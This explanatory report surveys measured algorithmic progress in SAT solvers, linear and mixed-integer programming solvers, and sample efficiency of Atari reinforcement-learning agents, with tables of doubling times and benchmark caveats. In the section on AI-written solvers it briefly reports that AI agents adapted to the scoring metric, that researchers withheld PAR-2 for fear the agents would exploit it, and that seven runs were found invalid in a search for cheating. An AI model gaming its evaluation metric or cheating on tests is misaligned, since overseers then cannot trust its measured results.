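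In the early 1990s the dominant method was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver guesses a value for a variable, works out which other values follow, and reverses its latest guess when it reaches a contradiction. It keeps no record of why the guess failed, so if it had already guessed values for 20 unrelated variables, it could run into the same contradiction for every combination of those values, up to about a million times.

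Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which became the dominant method in the late 1990s, adds the cause of each contradiction to the formula as a new clause. In the example the new clause is (c), so the solver never tries making c false again. It can also undo all 20 unrelated guesses at once (backjumping) instead of reversing them one at a time.

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces the main improvements since then. Chaff (2001) introduced watched literals, which reduce the work of finding forced values. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its alternatives have failed, so the solver watches two alternatives in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails. SatElite (2005) simplified the formula before the search began, and many later competition winners copied this preprocessing. Rsat (2007) benefited from rapid restarts, in which the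 solver drops its current guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. PrecoSAT (2009) also simplified the formula during the search, a technique called inprocessing.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote SAT solvers from several generations in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks. This helps separate the value of a method from the skill of its programmers. Fichte and colleagues ran his solvers on 200 instances using a 2019 computer. The DPLL solver finished 4 and the CDCL solver 98. Adding a preprocessor raised the DPLL solver's total to 45 but the CDCL solver's only to 104.

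### The Time Leap Challenge

In their main experiment, Fichte and colleagues compared two teams of solvers. The old solvers, Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), ran on a 2019 computer with an Intel Xeon processor at 3.0 GHz. The new solvers, Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), ran on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III at 467 MHz. Each team also ran on the other machine. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of the 200 instances. Both machines had recent operating systems and compilers, so the results exclude progress in either.

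| Instances solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, virtual best | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, virtual best | 124 | 198 |

The virtual best solver is an imaginary one that picks, for each instance, the fastest solver in the group.

New solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 instances, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new machine. They also solved more instances in eight of the nine possible pairings between individual solvers, although the paper counts only seven. But the two virtual best solvers each solved 124.

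The old solvers on the old machine solve 53 instances. The new machine alone adds 27 and the new solvers alone add 41, a total of 68, while using both adds 138. The other 70 instances, about half of the total gain, are solved only when both improve.

A time limit can produce this effect even when the speed-ups from hardware and algorithms are independent, so the effect doesn't necessarily mean that new solvers are especially well suited to new machines. Suppose an old solver takes 50,000 seconds to solve an instance on the old machine, and better hardware and better algorithms each make this ten times as fast. Either improvement alone cuts the time to 5,000 seconds, which is still over the limit. Together they cut it to 500 seconds, so the instance counts as solved.

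The Shapley value, which averages over the two possible orders, attributes 62 of the 138 instances to hardware and 76 to algorithms. For the virtual best solvers, each improvement alone adds 37 instances and the combination adds another 37, so hardware and algorithms get equal credit.

Individual solvers varied widely around these averages. Grasp solved 73 instances on the old machine and 76 on the new one, a gain of only three from twenty years of hardware progress. Siege went from 37 to 93. Among the new solvers, MapleSat19 solved the most instances on the new machine, 195, and the fewest on the old one, 77. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suspect that the solver's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

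Each team had only three solvers, so its average depends heavily on which ones were chosen. Fichte and colleagues also tested SATO, a solver from 2000, which finished 19 instances on the new machine. If SATO had replaced Grasp, the old solvers' average on that machine would have been 61 instead of 80.

The choice of instances may have favoured the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues tested several collections with Glucose, one of the solvers being compared, and chose a collection built from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Many developers had used that collection to tune their solvers, which could have helped programs from 2016 and 2019 but not those from 2003 or earlier.

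The same choice limits how much recent progress the test can show. On the 2019 machine, siege (2003) solved 93 instances, MiniSat (2008) solved 178 and MapleSat19 solved 195. Most of the improvement seems to have come in the first five years, but MiniSat left only 22 instances unsolved.

Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Biere and colleagues later had to patch several historic solvers that gave wrong results, so the old solvers' totals may include some wrong answers.

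### Where the two-year figure comes from

Erdil and colleagues needed a doubling time for SAT solvers to estimate the returns to research. They started from the statement in Fichte and colleagues' abstract that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware. Assuming that hardware speed doubled every two years, following Moore's law, and that algorithms improved at the same rate, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency also doubled every two years. They call their doubling times coarse approximations, and note that progress was faster on some SAT instances and substantially slower on others.

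The first part of this inference rests on the strong assumption that new hardware speeds up every instance by one factor and new algorithms speed up every instance by another. Equal numbers of solved instances would then suggest that the two factors are about equal. New hardware may speed up all instances by roughly the same factor, but a new algorithmic technique can make a hopeless instance easy and leave another no faster to solve than before.

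The second part is weaker, because programs do not speed up as fast as transistor counts grow. The solvers in the experiment were sequential, so they could not use the transistors that went into additional processor cores. If speed had doubled every two years, the 2019 machine would have been about 1,000 times as fast as the 1999 one, but its clock was only 6.4 times as fast. Its larger caches and the extra work it did per clock cycle are unlikely to account for the remaining factor of 160. Fichte and colleagues quote Moore's original 1965 prediction of a doubling every year, which by the same reasoning would give SAT solvers a doubling time of one year.

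The counts of solved instances are not enough to calculate the missing speed-up. If a solver becomes ten times as fast, it newly solves the instances that used to take between 900 and 9,000 seconds, and a benchmark set might contain five such instances or fifty.

Results from the 2026 SAT Competition show how little a count can change when computing power rises. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report from the group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives these figures for the winners:

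| Track | Cores | Seconds per instance | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 301 |

The parallel winner had 6.4 times as many core-seconds as the main winner and solved 24 more instances. The cloud winner had five times as many core-seconds as the parallel winner and solved one more instance. Parallel solvers use extra cores imperfectly, and the machines differed, but readers could not infer the difference in computing power from the last column.

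A more realistic figure for hardware comes from linear programming, where researchers found that about 20 years of hardware progress made the same solvers roughly 20 times as fast. If hardware and algorithms each made SAT solvers 20 times as fast between 1999 and 2019, algorithmic efficiency doubled every 20/log₂(20) ≈ 4.6 years.

| Assumed speed-up from hardware over 20 years | Implied doubling time for algorithms |
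|---|---|
| 6.4 times (clock speed alone) | 7.5 years |
| 20 times (linear programming codes) | 4.6 years |
| 1,024 times (doubling every two years) | 2 years |

A doubling time of 4.6 years means growth of 16% a year instead of 41%, and would more than halve the naive estimate of the returns to research effort. This calculation is only an illustration, because linear programming codes use processors and memory differently from SAT solvers, and the tests ran on different machines. The phrase "at least as much" is also consistent with faster algorithmic progress. A proper estimate would need running times for the same instances on all four combinations of old and new solvers and machines, with a time limit long enough for the old solvers to finish.

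### Past winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues wanted to test a claim by other researchers that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in performance for nearly two decades. They ran 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, on the same type of 2016 processor so that hardware differences would not affect the comparison. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per instance on benchmark sets from six competitions held between 2002 and 2022.

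Newer solvers generally solved more instances on all six sets. In most years the improvement was small, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came with preprocessing in the mid-2000s, and another in 2016 or 2019, depending on the benchmark set. Biere and colleagues attribute the later jump partly to more aggressive variable elimination and partly to local search, which changes a complete assignment step by step to satisfy more clauses. As with Stockfish, a single doubling time would hide these jumps.

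Speed-ups could be calculated from the data of Biere and colleagues, though they did not do so. They plot how many instances each solver finishes within any time limit up to 5,000 seconds. If an old solver needed a limit of 5,000 seconds to finish 100 instances and a new one a limit of 50 seconds, the new one would be 100 times as fast by this measure. The result would depend on the number of instances chosen, much as the rate for image classification depends on the target accuracy.

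Tuning is a concern here too, because developers test new techniques on instances from past competitions. The 2022 winner, which built on the 2021 winner, did better than its predecessor on the 2021 instances. But on the 2022 instances, which were new to both, the 2021 winner ranked higher, according to a talk by Biere on the project. The long-run improvement is harder to attribute to tuning, since recent solvers also did well on the 2002 instances, which their developers are unlikely to have used for tuning. The 2019 winner did best on that set, ahead of the winners from 2020 to 2022.

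Progress on competition instances does not always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, in which competition winners from 2016 to 2020 were no better than MiniSat except on two families of instances. In another study, on a type of problem common in software verification, recent solvers beat MiniSat, but the second-best competition solver ranked only seventh. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all organise or enter the SAT Competition and so have an interest in showing that solvers improve.

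The competition's yearly totals can't replace such experiments, because the hardware and limits change. The SAT Competition's *SAT2002 competition news* (2002) reports that solvers had 40 minutes and 900 MB of memory per instance on a 450 MHz Pentium III. The 2026 main track allowed 5,000 seconds and 32 GB on a modern Xeon. The instances also change, even when the time limit stays the same. According to the competition's official results, the winner of the parallel track solved 337 instances in 2025 but only 300 in 2026. The drop presumably reflects a different set of instances, since the older solvers were still available.

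### Solvers that AI systems improve or write

Language models now write parts of SAT solvers, and sometimes whole ones. The first systems let a model rewrite only a few of the rules a solver uses to make decisions. Sun and co-authors used one of these systems, AutoSAT, to beat MiniSat and tuned versions of it on 12 of 19 datasets, but they beat the stronger solver Kissat on only 4. Sun, Ye and colleagues then developed AutoModSAT. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), they report 40% better performance than the solver they started from and 30% better than leading solvers.

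*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents edit a solver's entire code. The agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and revised the code over 70 rounds. Yu and colleagues tested each round's version on the 400 instances from that competition. The best version solved 347 of the 2025 instances, compared with 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up.

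After 70 rounds of revision, the revised solver solved 13 more instances than the winner, or about 4% more. Yu and colleagues ran all these solvers on their own computers, where the winner solved 7 more instances than in the official competition and the runner-up solved 10 more. The different test environment thus raised these totals by almost as much as the revised solver's lead over the winner.

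The agents had received feedback only on the 2024 instances, so the 2025 instances are still a much better test. Some of them may not have been new, since the organisers of recent competitions have allowed up to a quarter of the instances to come from earlier years.

The agents also adapted to the way Yu and colleagues scored them. For the first 33 rounds, the main feedback was the number of instances solved, and the agents concentrated on proving formulas unsatisfiable. Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's score, PAR-2, during those rounds because they worried that the agents would exploit it. PAR-2 averages running times and counts each unsolved instance as twice the time limit. Once the feedback included PAR-2, the agents shifted towards solving satisfiable instances faster, which had slightly more effect on the score.

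Wrong answers are a more serious risk, but they are easy to catch in SAT. Yu and colleagues checked every solution against its formula and used an independent program to check every proof that a formula had no solution. Of the versions they tested, 11 crashed on some instances, 4 failed the correctness checks and 9 performed significantly worse.

The developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, the overall winner in 2025, used language models to improve an existing solver, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe that year's winners as human-designed. Under the SAT Competition's current rules (*Competition Tracks*), AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers compete for separate awards and cannot win the regular prizes.

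Green and colleagues had AI agents write specialised solvers from scratch. They took 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin, and gave the agents 80% of each family's instances. They tested the solvers on the other 20%, with a limit of 600 seconds. For each family, the baseline was whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the same 80%.

The specialists beat the baseline on 121 of the 189 families. Their PAR-2 scores were on average 12 times lower, or 5 times lower when the scores included the time to check the answers. Each specialist cost about $37 and took about an hour and a half to produce. Green and colleagues looked for cheating, found seven invalid runs and repeated them.

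These gains are not comparable to a fivefold improvement in a general-purpose solver. The specialist solvers used known algorithms, and many identified the original problem behind the formula. One detected formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by counting the rooks and rows. Most specialist solvers did not attempt formulas from other families.

The average also covers a wide range of results. On one family, the specialist's score was 917 times better than the baseline's before proof checking but more than three times worse after it, because its proofs took so long to check. On another, the specialist's score became 10,000 times worse because of a single formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, a kind the agent had not seen in that family. A ratio of PAR-2 scores is also not a true speed-up, because an instance that the baseline cannot solve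 within the time limit counts as 1,200 seconds, whether solving it would have taken 20 minutes or a year.

Practical gains were more modest. Green and colleagues tried specialists in five real systems, including tools for checking circuits and software, and beat the existing method on new problems in two of them. Some of the existing tools either saved time by not producing proofs or used faster methods designed for their task.

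Green and colleagues also state that a general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. But satsuma-iter+kissat, which combines Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in formulas, was the overall winner of the main track, so the claim probably refers to one of the competition's sub-tracks.

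## Linear programming: solver speed since the 1980s

Researchers have timed old and new linear programming solvers on the same instances, unlike for SAT, so the doubling time can be calculated directly from the measurements. Solver speed doubled about every 1.4 years until the early 2000s and about every six years after that. Part of this slowdown is real, but the two figures also come from different instances and methods of comparison.

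### Simplex, barrier and presolve

Suppose a refinery earns $3 on each barrel of petrol and $2 on each barrel of diesel. It has enough crude oil for 4,000 barrels a day in total, and its petrol unit can handle at most 3,000. If x and y are the daily quantities of petrol and diesel in thousands of barrels, the linear program is:

maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The allowed points form a region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). If a program like this has a best value, at least one corner achieves it. Here the best corner is (3, 1), which earns $11,000 a day. A program with a million variables has far too many corners to list.

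The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region. From (0, 0) it can move to (3, 0), worth 9, and then to (3, 1), worth 11, where it stops because both neighbouring corners are worth less. This is the primal version. The dual version starts from a point that violates some constraints but would otherwise be optimal, and removes the violations one at a time.

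Barrier methods, or interior-point methods, approach the best corner through the inside of the region. They add a term to the objective that falls steeply near every boundary:

3x + 2y + μ × [ln x + ln y + ln(4 − x − y) + ln(3 − x)]

The solver moves towards the maximum of this function while it shrinks μ. The maximum is near (1.92, 1.69) for μ = 1 and near (2.89, 1.06) for μ = 0.1, and it approaches (3, 1) as μ approaches zero. Barrier methods usually need few steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations. The result is close to a corner but not on it, so commercial solvers usually finish with crossover, a simplex-like procedure that moves to an exact corner.

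Presolve shrinks the program before either method starts. If the refinery's model also contained the constraint 2x + y ≤ 20, presolve could delete it, because x is at most 3 and y at most 4, so 2x + y never exceeds 10. Presolve also tightens bounds and removes variables, and each simplification can make others possible.

### A thousandfold gain by 2001

Most of the early measurements come from Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi. *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Bixby, 2002) reports that since 1987, algorithms and machines had each made solving linear programs about a thousand times faster. Together, these gains cut a year of computing to about half a minute. A thousandfold gain over 14 years means that speed from algorithms alone doubled about every 1.4 years. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming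 Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives updated figures for 1988 to 2004, with a factor of 3,300 from algorithms and 1,600 from machines, which again gives a doubling time of about 1.4 years for algorithms.

In the mid-1980s many specialists had thought that the simplex method had little room left for improvement. One airline model from that time, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, defeated the first version of CPLEX, which ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without solving it. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, lists later times for the same model, all with CPLEX 3.0 on one workstation:

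| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, original rule for choosing each step | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge rule | 273 |

The choice of method alone made a 100-fold difference. The 3,300-fold gain includes improvements from switching methods, since it compares primal simplex with the fastest of primal, dual and barrier. This comparison is reasonable because users in 2004 had all three, but following a single method may give a much smaller figure. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Bixby's 2002 paper for a speed-up of just over 50 times between CPLEX 1.0 and 7.1, which would mean a doubling time of about 2.3 years.

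Gains on single models could be far larger than the average. Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints, all on the same type of processor. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. Speed therefore rose by a factor of 43,500, doubling about every year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, an early survey of such trends, Grace thought it very likely that this example was picked to show a large speed-up.

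The average gain was already much smaller by the late 1990s. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) report in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that Bixby's geometric mean speed-up from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3 over 677 instances, a doubling time of 3.3 years. On models with more than 500,000 constraints, the speed-up was over 20, a doubling time of less than a year. If the thousandfold gain since 1987 had applied to the same 677 instances, solvers would have become about 430 times faster on them between 1987 and 1997.

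Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. In 2022 he wrote that this pause had ended in about 2015, and estimated that simplex had become about three times as fast on large models since then.

### The comparison of 2001 with 2020

Koch and colleagues compared two virtual best solvers rather than single programs, because commercial solvers with almost the same average speed had differed by a factor of up to 1,000 on individual instances. For each instance, the old virtual solver used the fastest result from CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and MOSEK 3.2 (2003). The new one used the fastest result from later versions of these three programs, plus Gurobi and COPT, which did not exist in 2001. Using five programs instead of three gives the new solver a small advantage, because an extra program can lower the best time but cannot raise it.

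All the solvers ran on the same eight-core Intel i7-9700K computer. The new solvers ran with one thread and with eight, and the faster run counted. The old ones could use only one thread, except for the barrier methods of Xpress and MOSEK. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from the ability to use several cores, which would not have helped on a typical computer of 2001.

Most of the 60 instances came from the public benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann maintains at Arizona State University, or from MIPLIB 2017, a library of mixed-integer problems, with the whole-number requirements dropped. Koch and colleagues added three energy models that had not appeared in any benchmark. They excluded instances that the old solvers solved in under 10 seconds or the new ones in under one second.

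Both virtual solvers finished 56 of the 60 instances within 24 hours. On those 56, the new one was about nine times as fast by the shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant (here one second) to every time so that very short runs do not dominate. A ninefold speedup over 19 years means that speed doubled about every six years.

Koch and colleagues measured hardware progress separately by running old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the new computer. In one test, they solved 33 linear programs with the barrier method of CPLEX 7, using one thread and no crossover. The new computer was 21 times as fast on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times.

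The other test used network simplex, a version of simplex for finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12 needed exactly the same number of iterations on all 16 instances, which suggests that this part of the code had hardly changed. Koch and colleagues give the individual times in a set of slides, and the averages were:

| Program and machine | Average seconds |
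|---|---|
| CPLEX 7 on the Pentium III | 1,146 |
| CPLEX 7 on the i7 | 56 |
| CPLEX 12 on the i7 | 56 |
| CPLEX 12 on the i7, with all cores busy | 121 |

The new machine was 20 times as fast when no other programs were running, but only about nine times as fast when other programs were also using its memory. In the first case, the speedup on individual instances ranged from 16 to 39 times.

Multiplying 20 by 9 gives the total speed-up of about 180. The multiplication is valid because the first factor compares the old code on the old and new machines, and the second compares the old and new code on the new machine, although the two comparisons used different instances. Unlike in the SAT experiment, nobody ran the new programs on the old machine, because modern 64-bit code does not run on a Pentium III. The data therefore cannot show how much of the ninefold gain depends on modern hardware.

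### How much of the slowdown is real

| Period | Comparison | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2001 | Bixby's overall estimate | about 1,000 | 1.4 years |
| 1997–2001 | 677 instances | 2.3 | 3.3 years |
| 1997–2001 | Models with over 500,000 constraints | over 20 | under 1 year |
| 2001–2020 | Virtual best solvers | 9 | 6 years |
| 2015–2022 | Simplex on large models | about 3 | 4.4 years |

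Progress slowed. Bixby reported the pause after 2004 even though he worked for a company that sells solvers and had an incentive to advertise progress. Koch and colleagues also describe theoretical progress as quite limited. They found that a given algorithm in a given solver had often not become faster, and that the gain came from choosing better among algorithms.

But the change from 1.4 to six years probably exaggerates the slowdown. Bixby started from a single method in a new program, whereas Koch and colleagues started from the best of three mature programs, each with several methods. The largest early gains were also on models that ran for weeks on the old code, and a 24-hour limit excludes such models. Since larger models tend to gain more, the average for any period depends on how many large models the test set includes.

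### How a time limit can produce almost any factor

When the old solver never finishes an instance, its running time may be recorded as the time limit. Raising the limit from one hour to 24 then makes the measured speed-up on that instance 24 times as large, even though the solvers haven't changed. Koch and colleagues point out that anyone who can choose both the test set and the time limit can obtain any speed-up by adding instances that the old solver cannot solve and letting it run longer.

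They demonstrated this on the 240 mixed-integer instances of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. The columns show the measured speed-up when an unsolved instance counts as 1, 10 or 100 times the limit:

| Time limit | Counts as 1 × limit | 10 × limit | 100 × limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Koch and colleagues therefore averaged only over instances that both generations could solve, and reported separately how many only the new solvers could. They think their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, because the old codes could not solve many instances that now take seconds. Leaving out these instances matters much more for mixed-integer problems than for linear programs, because the old codes can still solve all but a very few of today's linear programs given enough time and memory.

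The old 32-bit programs could use at most 4 GB of memory, a serious restriction, so the ninefold gain does not measure progress on models that need more. The largest linear program in the Xpress developers' collection has more than 200 million variables, and current software solves it in about an hour and a half.

The choice of benchmark instances may also have inflated the factor of nine. Developers have tuned recent solvers on public instances, and instances usually enter a collection because they were difficult for some existing solver.

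An instance called zib03, with 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, shows how hard it can be to attribute a speed-up. When it became public in 2008, no solver could handle it. The barrier method needed at least 256 GB of memory, which few computers had. In April 2009 Christian Bliek solved it with CPLEX by keeping part of the data outside main memory. The run took 139 days, at 56 hours per iteration. Because the instance had been unsolvable a year earlier, that first year's progress cannot be expressed as a finite speed-up. Modern codes later solved it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times as fast, but on a machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory, while the 2009 run used eight threads. Much of the gain must have come from the extra memory and cores, but we cannot tell how much from the two times alone.

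### Why mixed-integer problems gained more

On mixed-integer problems, Koch and colleagues found an algorithmic gain of about 50 times over the same two decades, a doubling time of about three and a half years. This average covers only 105 of their 339 instances. In the MIPLIB 2017 set, 149 of the 240 instances were not solved by any old solver within a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these 149 in 104 seconds on average.

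Mixed-integer solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number requirements and solving the resulting linear program. If that solution has a fractional value, such as 3.5 warehouses, the solver creates two new problems, one with at most 3 warehouses and one with at least 4, and repeats the process on each. It abandons a branch when the solution to its linear program is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. This method, called branch and bound, can create an enormous number of subproblems (nodes).

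Mixed-integer solvers search a tree of nodes, and an improvement near the top can remove everything below it. One instance, neos1171737, took the old solvers 28,354 nodes and 32 hours on the Pentium III. The new solvers on the i7 needed one node and 2.7 seconds. Of the combined speed-up of 43,725, hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 and software for a factor of roughly 2,000. Linear programming solvers have no search tree to shrink, but making them faster also helps mixed-integer solvers, which solve a linear program at every node.

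*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives a small example of how much one idea can matter. The problem is to maximise x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any integers. Without the integer requirement, the maximum is 0.5. Branching on x never changes this, because y can still take a value that makes the sum 0.5, so the search never ends. But for integers 2x + 2y is even, so it cannot exceed 0, and presolve can use this to find the answer without any search.

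Bixby compared CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 on identical machines, using nearly 1,900 real-world models. The largest speedup, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added ideas from about thirty years of published research that commercial solvers had not used. A doubling time for these years therefore partly reflects when a company chose to use existing research.

The total gain in this test was a factor of more than 29,000, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Lodi that compared the first and last of the same versions directly on 1,734 models and found a factor of 67.9, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Most of the difference probably comes from how the gains were calculated. Bixby measured the gain from each version to the next and multiplied the results. Each step left out models that neither version could solve, so models without any progress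 did not pull the average down. A direct comparison with a time limit instead understates the gain, because the old version fails on so many models. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of Lodi's models within 30,000 seconds, compared with 67% for CPLEX 11.

Mixed-integer solvers kept getting faster while linear programming stalled. Gurobi's mixed-integer solver became 38.6 times as fast between 2009 and 2015, by the company's own measurements. Bixby multiplied this by the CPLEX gain to get a speedup of 1.1 million times since 1991, or 1.8 times a year. This estimate has all the uncertainty of the chained calculation.

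### Linear programming on graphics processors

Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver in 2020 that used graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small cores that perform the same operation on different data. Simplex and barrier methods spend much of their time solving systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zeros, and GPUs are poorly suited to this.

PDLP avoids these systems. It is a first-order method, which improves its answer through many cheap steps, and its basic steps are:

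new x = max(0, x + τ(c − Aᵀp))

new p = max(0, p + σ(A(2 × new x − x) − b))

Here x lists the quantities and c their profits, while A and b hold the coefficients and limits of the constraints. The list p contains a price for each constraint, and τ and σ are step sizes. A quantity rises if its profit per unit exceeds the value of the resources each unit uses at current prices, and a resource's price rises if the plan uses more of it than the limit allows. For the refinery, x converges to (3, 1) and p to (2, 1). Each step only multiplies a matrix by a vector, which is easy to divide among thousands of cores. PDLP also restarts the process from time to time to speed up convergence.

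The best-known GPU versions belong to the cuPDLP family, and NVIDIA's cuOpt library includes another implementation. Huang and colleagues report that cuPDLP-C, written in C, was 50% faster than the Julia original and reached a top ranking in Mittelmann's benchmark on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. *cuPDLPx* (2025) reports a further two- to sixfold speed-up over cuPDLP, which its own developers measured on Mittelmann's instances and on MIPLIB problems without the whole-number requirements.

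Mittelmann's rankings are independent, so they are more credible than developers' own tests, but they don't measure speed-ups. The companies taking part also change. Alibaba withdrew its solver, MindOpt, in December 2024, after it ranked third in two linear programming benchmarks. The main tests run on an ordinary processor, an Intel i7-11700K, so their times are not directly comparable with those from the A6000.

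GPU solvers also tend to give less accurate answers. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) explains that PDLP and its relatives stop when the relative error, measured for both constraint violations and the remaining distance from optimality, falls below a chosen tolerance. Huang and colleagues give a typical tolerance of about 10⁻⁴. For the refinery, an error of one part in 10,000 in the crude oil constraint would be less than half a barrel a day, which hardly matters. Such errors matter more in mixed-integer programming, where the solver needs an exact corner from which to restart simplex at later nodes. Crossover can find one, but a GPU helps little because crossover is essentially a simplex computation and runs one step after another.

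Solvers should be compared at the same tolerance, following the convention of measuring progress at a fixed result. Even then, the gain from replacing a barrier method on an ordinary processor with PDLP on a GPU cannot be credited to algorithms or hardware alone, because GPUs help the older methods little and much of PDLP's appeal depends on running on a GPU. Running PDLP on both kinds of processor isolates the hardware gain for that method, and the overview describes tests that include both. The speed-up from cuPDLP to *cuPDLPx* is easier to classify because both run on GPUs and the difference is mostly software.

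Hardware and algorithms both contributed to solver speedups long before GPUs. In the 1990s, the computer maker SGI and the CPLEX developers built a barrier solver about 40 times as fast as IBM's competing product. Bixby attributes a factor of 3 to 4 to newer hardware, 4 to 5 to running on eight processors, and 3 to 4 to a better order for eliminating variables from the equations. Only the last is clearly algorithmic. The parallel code was also new software, but it would have given no speedup on a single processor.

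## Reinforcement learning: how many samples an agent needs

Dorner estimated that from 2015 to 2020, the number of samples an agent needs to reach a fixed score on Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. Later results suggest a similar pace until at least 2023. But agents saved many of these samples by doing more computation on each one, so the trend does not show how fast the total cost of training fell.

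### Steps, frames and scores

The Atari simulator draws 60 frames per second of play. The agent looks at the screen, chooses a joystick action and usually holds it for four frames, which make up one environment step. A common training budget for one game is 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, equal to about 39 days of continuous play. (Dorner gives this as 38.6 hours, evidently a slip for days.) Some authors count frames and others count steps, but the doubling time is the same if the count is consistent.

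A training curve plots an agent's score against the number of frames it has seen. To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each score to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The human score comes from a professional tester who practised each game for about two hours. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the tester. An agent called DrQ scored 16.1, halfway between the two, so its human-normalised score is 50%. A later agent, BBF, scored 370.6, which gives a human-normalised score of 1,281%.

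A few results like that can dominate an average over many games, so Dorner used the median over 57 games, which is the score on the 29th-best game. However, an agent could fail completely on 28 games without lowering the median. A score of 100% is also far below the best human play, since human world records have a median of about 4,400%.

### Doubling times from published training curves

Dorner used an early algorithm's final score as a target and read from later algorithms' training curves how many frames each needed to reach it. For every publication date, he recorded the fewest frames any algorithm had needed so far, even if the new paper had not improved on that number. He then fitted an exponential curve to these records. The fit therefore takes periods without progress into account, as long as researchers kept publishing.

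The first target was the score of DQN, the 2015 program that made this set of games a standard test. DQN uses a neural network to predict how much future reward each possible action will bring. The other targets were the scores of its successors. Double DQN (DDQN) corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate rewards, Dueling DQN estimates the value of a situation separately from the value of each action, and C51 predicts the probabilities of a range of possible rewards.

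Dorner also tried other ways of fitting the curve. One used only the dates on which the record improved. Another treated the record as a continuous line up to a chosen end date. The table gives the resulting doubling times of sample efficiency in months:

| Target score | Record at each publication | Improvements only | Continuous to November 2019 | Continuous to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
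| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| DDQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14 | 13.8 | 17 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

Later authors most often quote the 11 months for DQN, but it is only one of four Atari results. Using the 18 months for C51 instead would cut a naive estimate of the returns to research effort by about 40%.

Dorner also studied simulated robots that have to walk, run or handle objects. Some agents receive the positions and speeds of the robot's parts directly from the simulator. For these, doubling times ranged from 5 to 24 months over ten combinations of task and target score, with an average of 11 months. For agents that receive only images of the robot, doubling times ranged from 4 to 9 months, with an average of 5. The image-based tasks date only from 2018, so their trend covers less than three years.

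Progress was faster on harder targets in some tasks and slower in others. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the doubling time was 24 months for a score of 1,000 but 8 months for a score of 3,000. On a running-robot task where the agent learned from images, it was 3.7 months for a score of 400 and 9.2 months for 800. Harder Atari targets also tended to have longer doubling times.

### Agents also used far more samples

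While agents needed fewer samples to reach a given score, the most ambitious projects used many more. Dorner found that the largest number of training frames per game rose 450-fold, from 200 million in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020, doubling about every 7 months. At normal speed, 90 billion frames would take more than 47 years to play.

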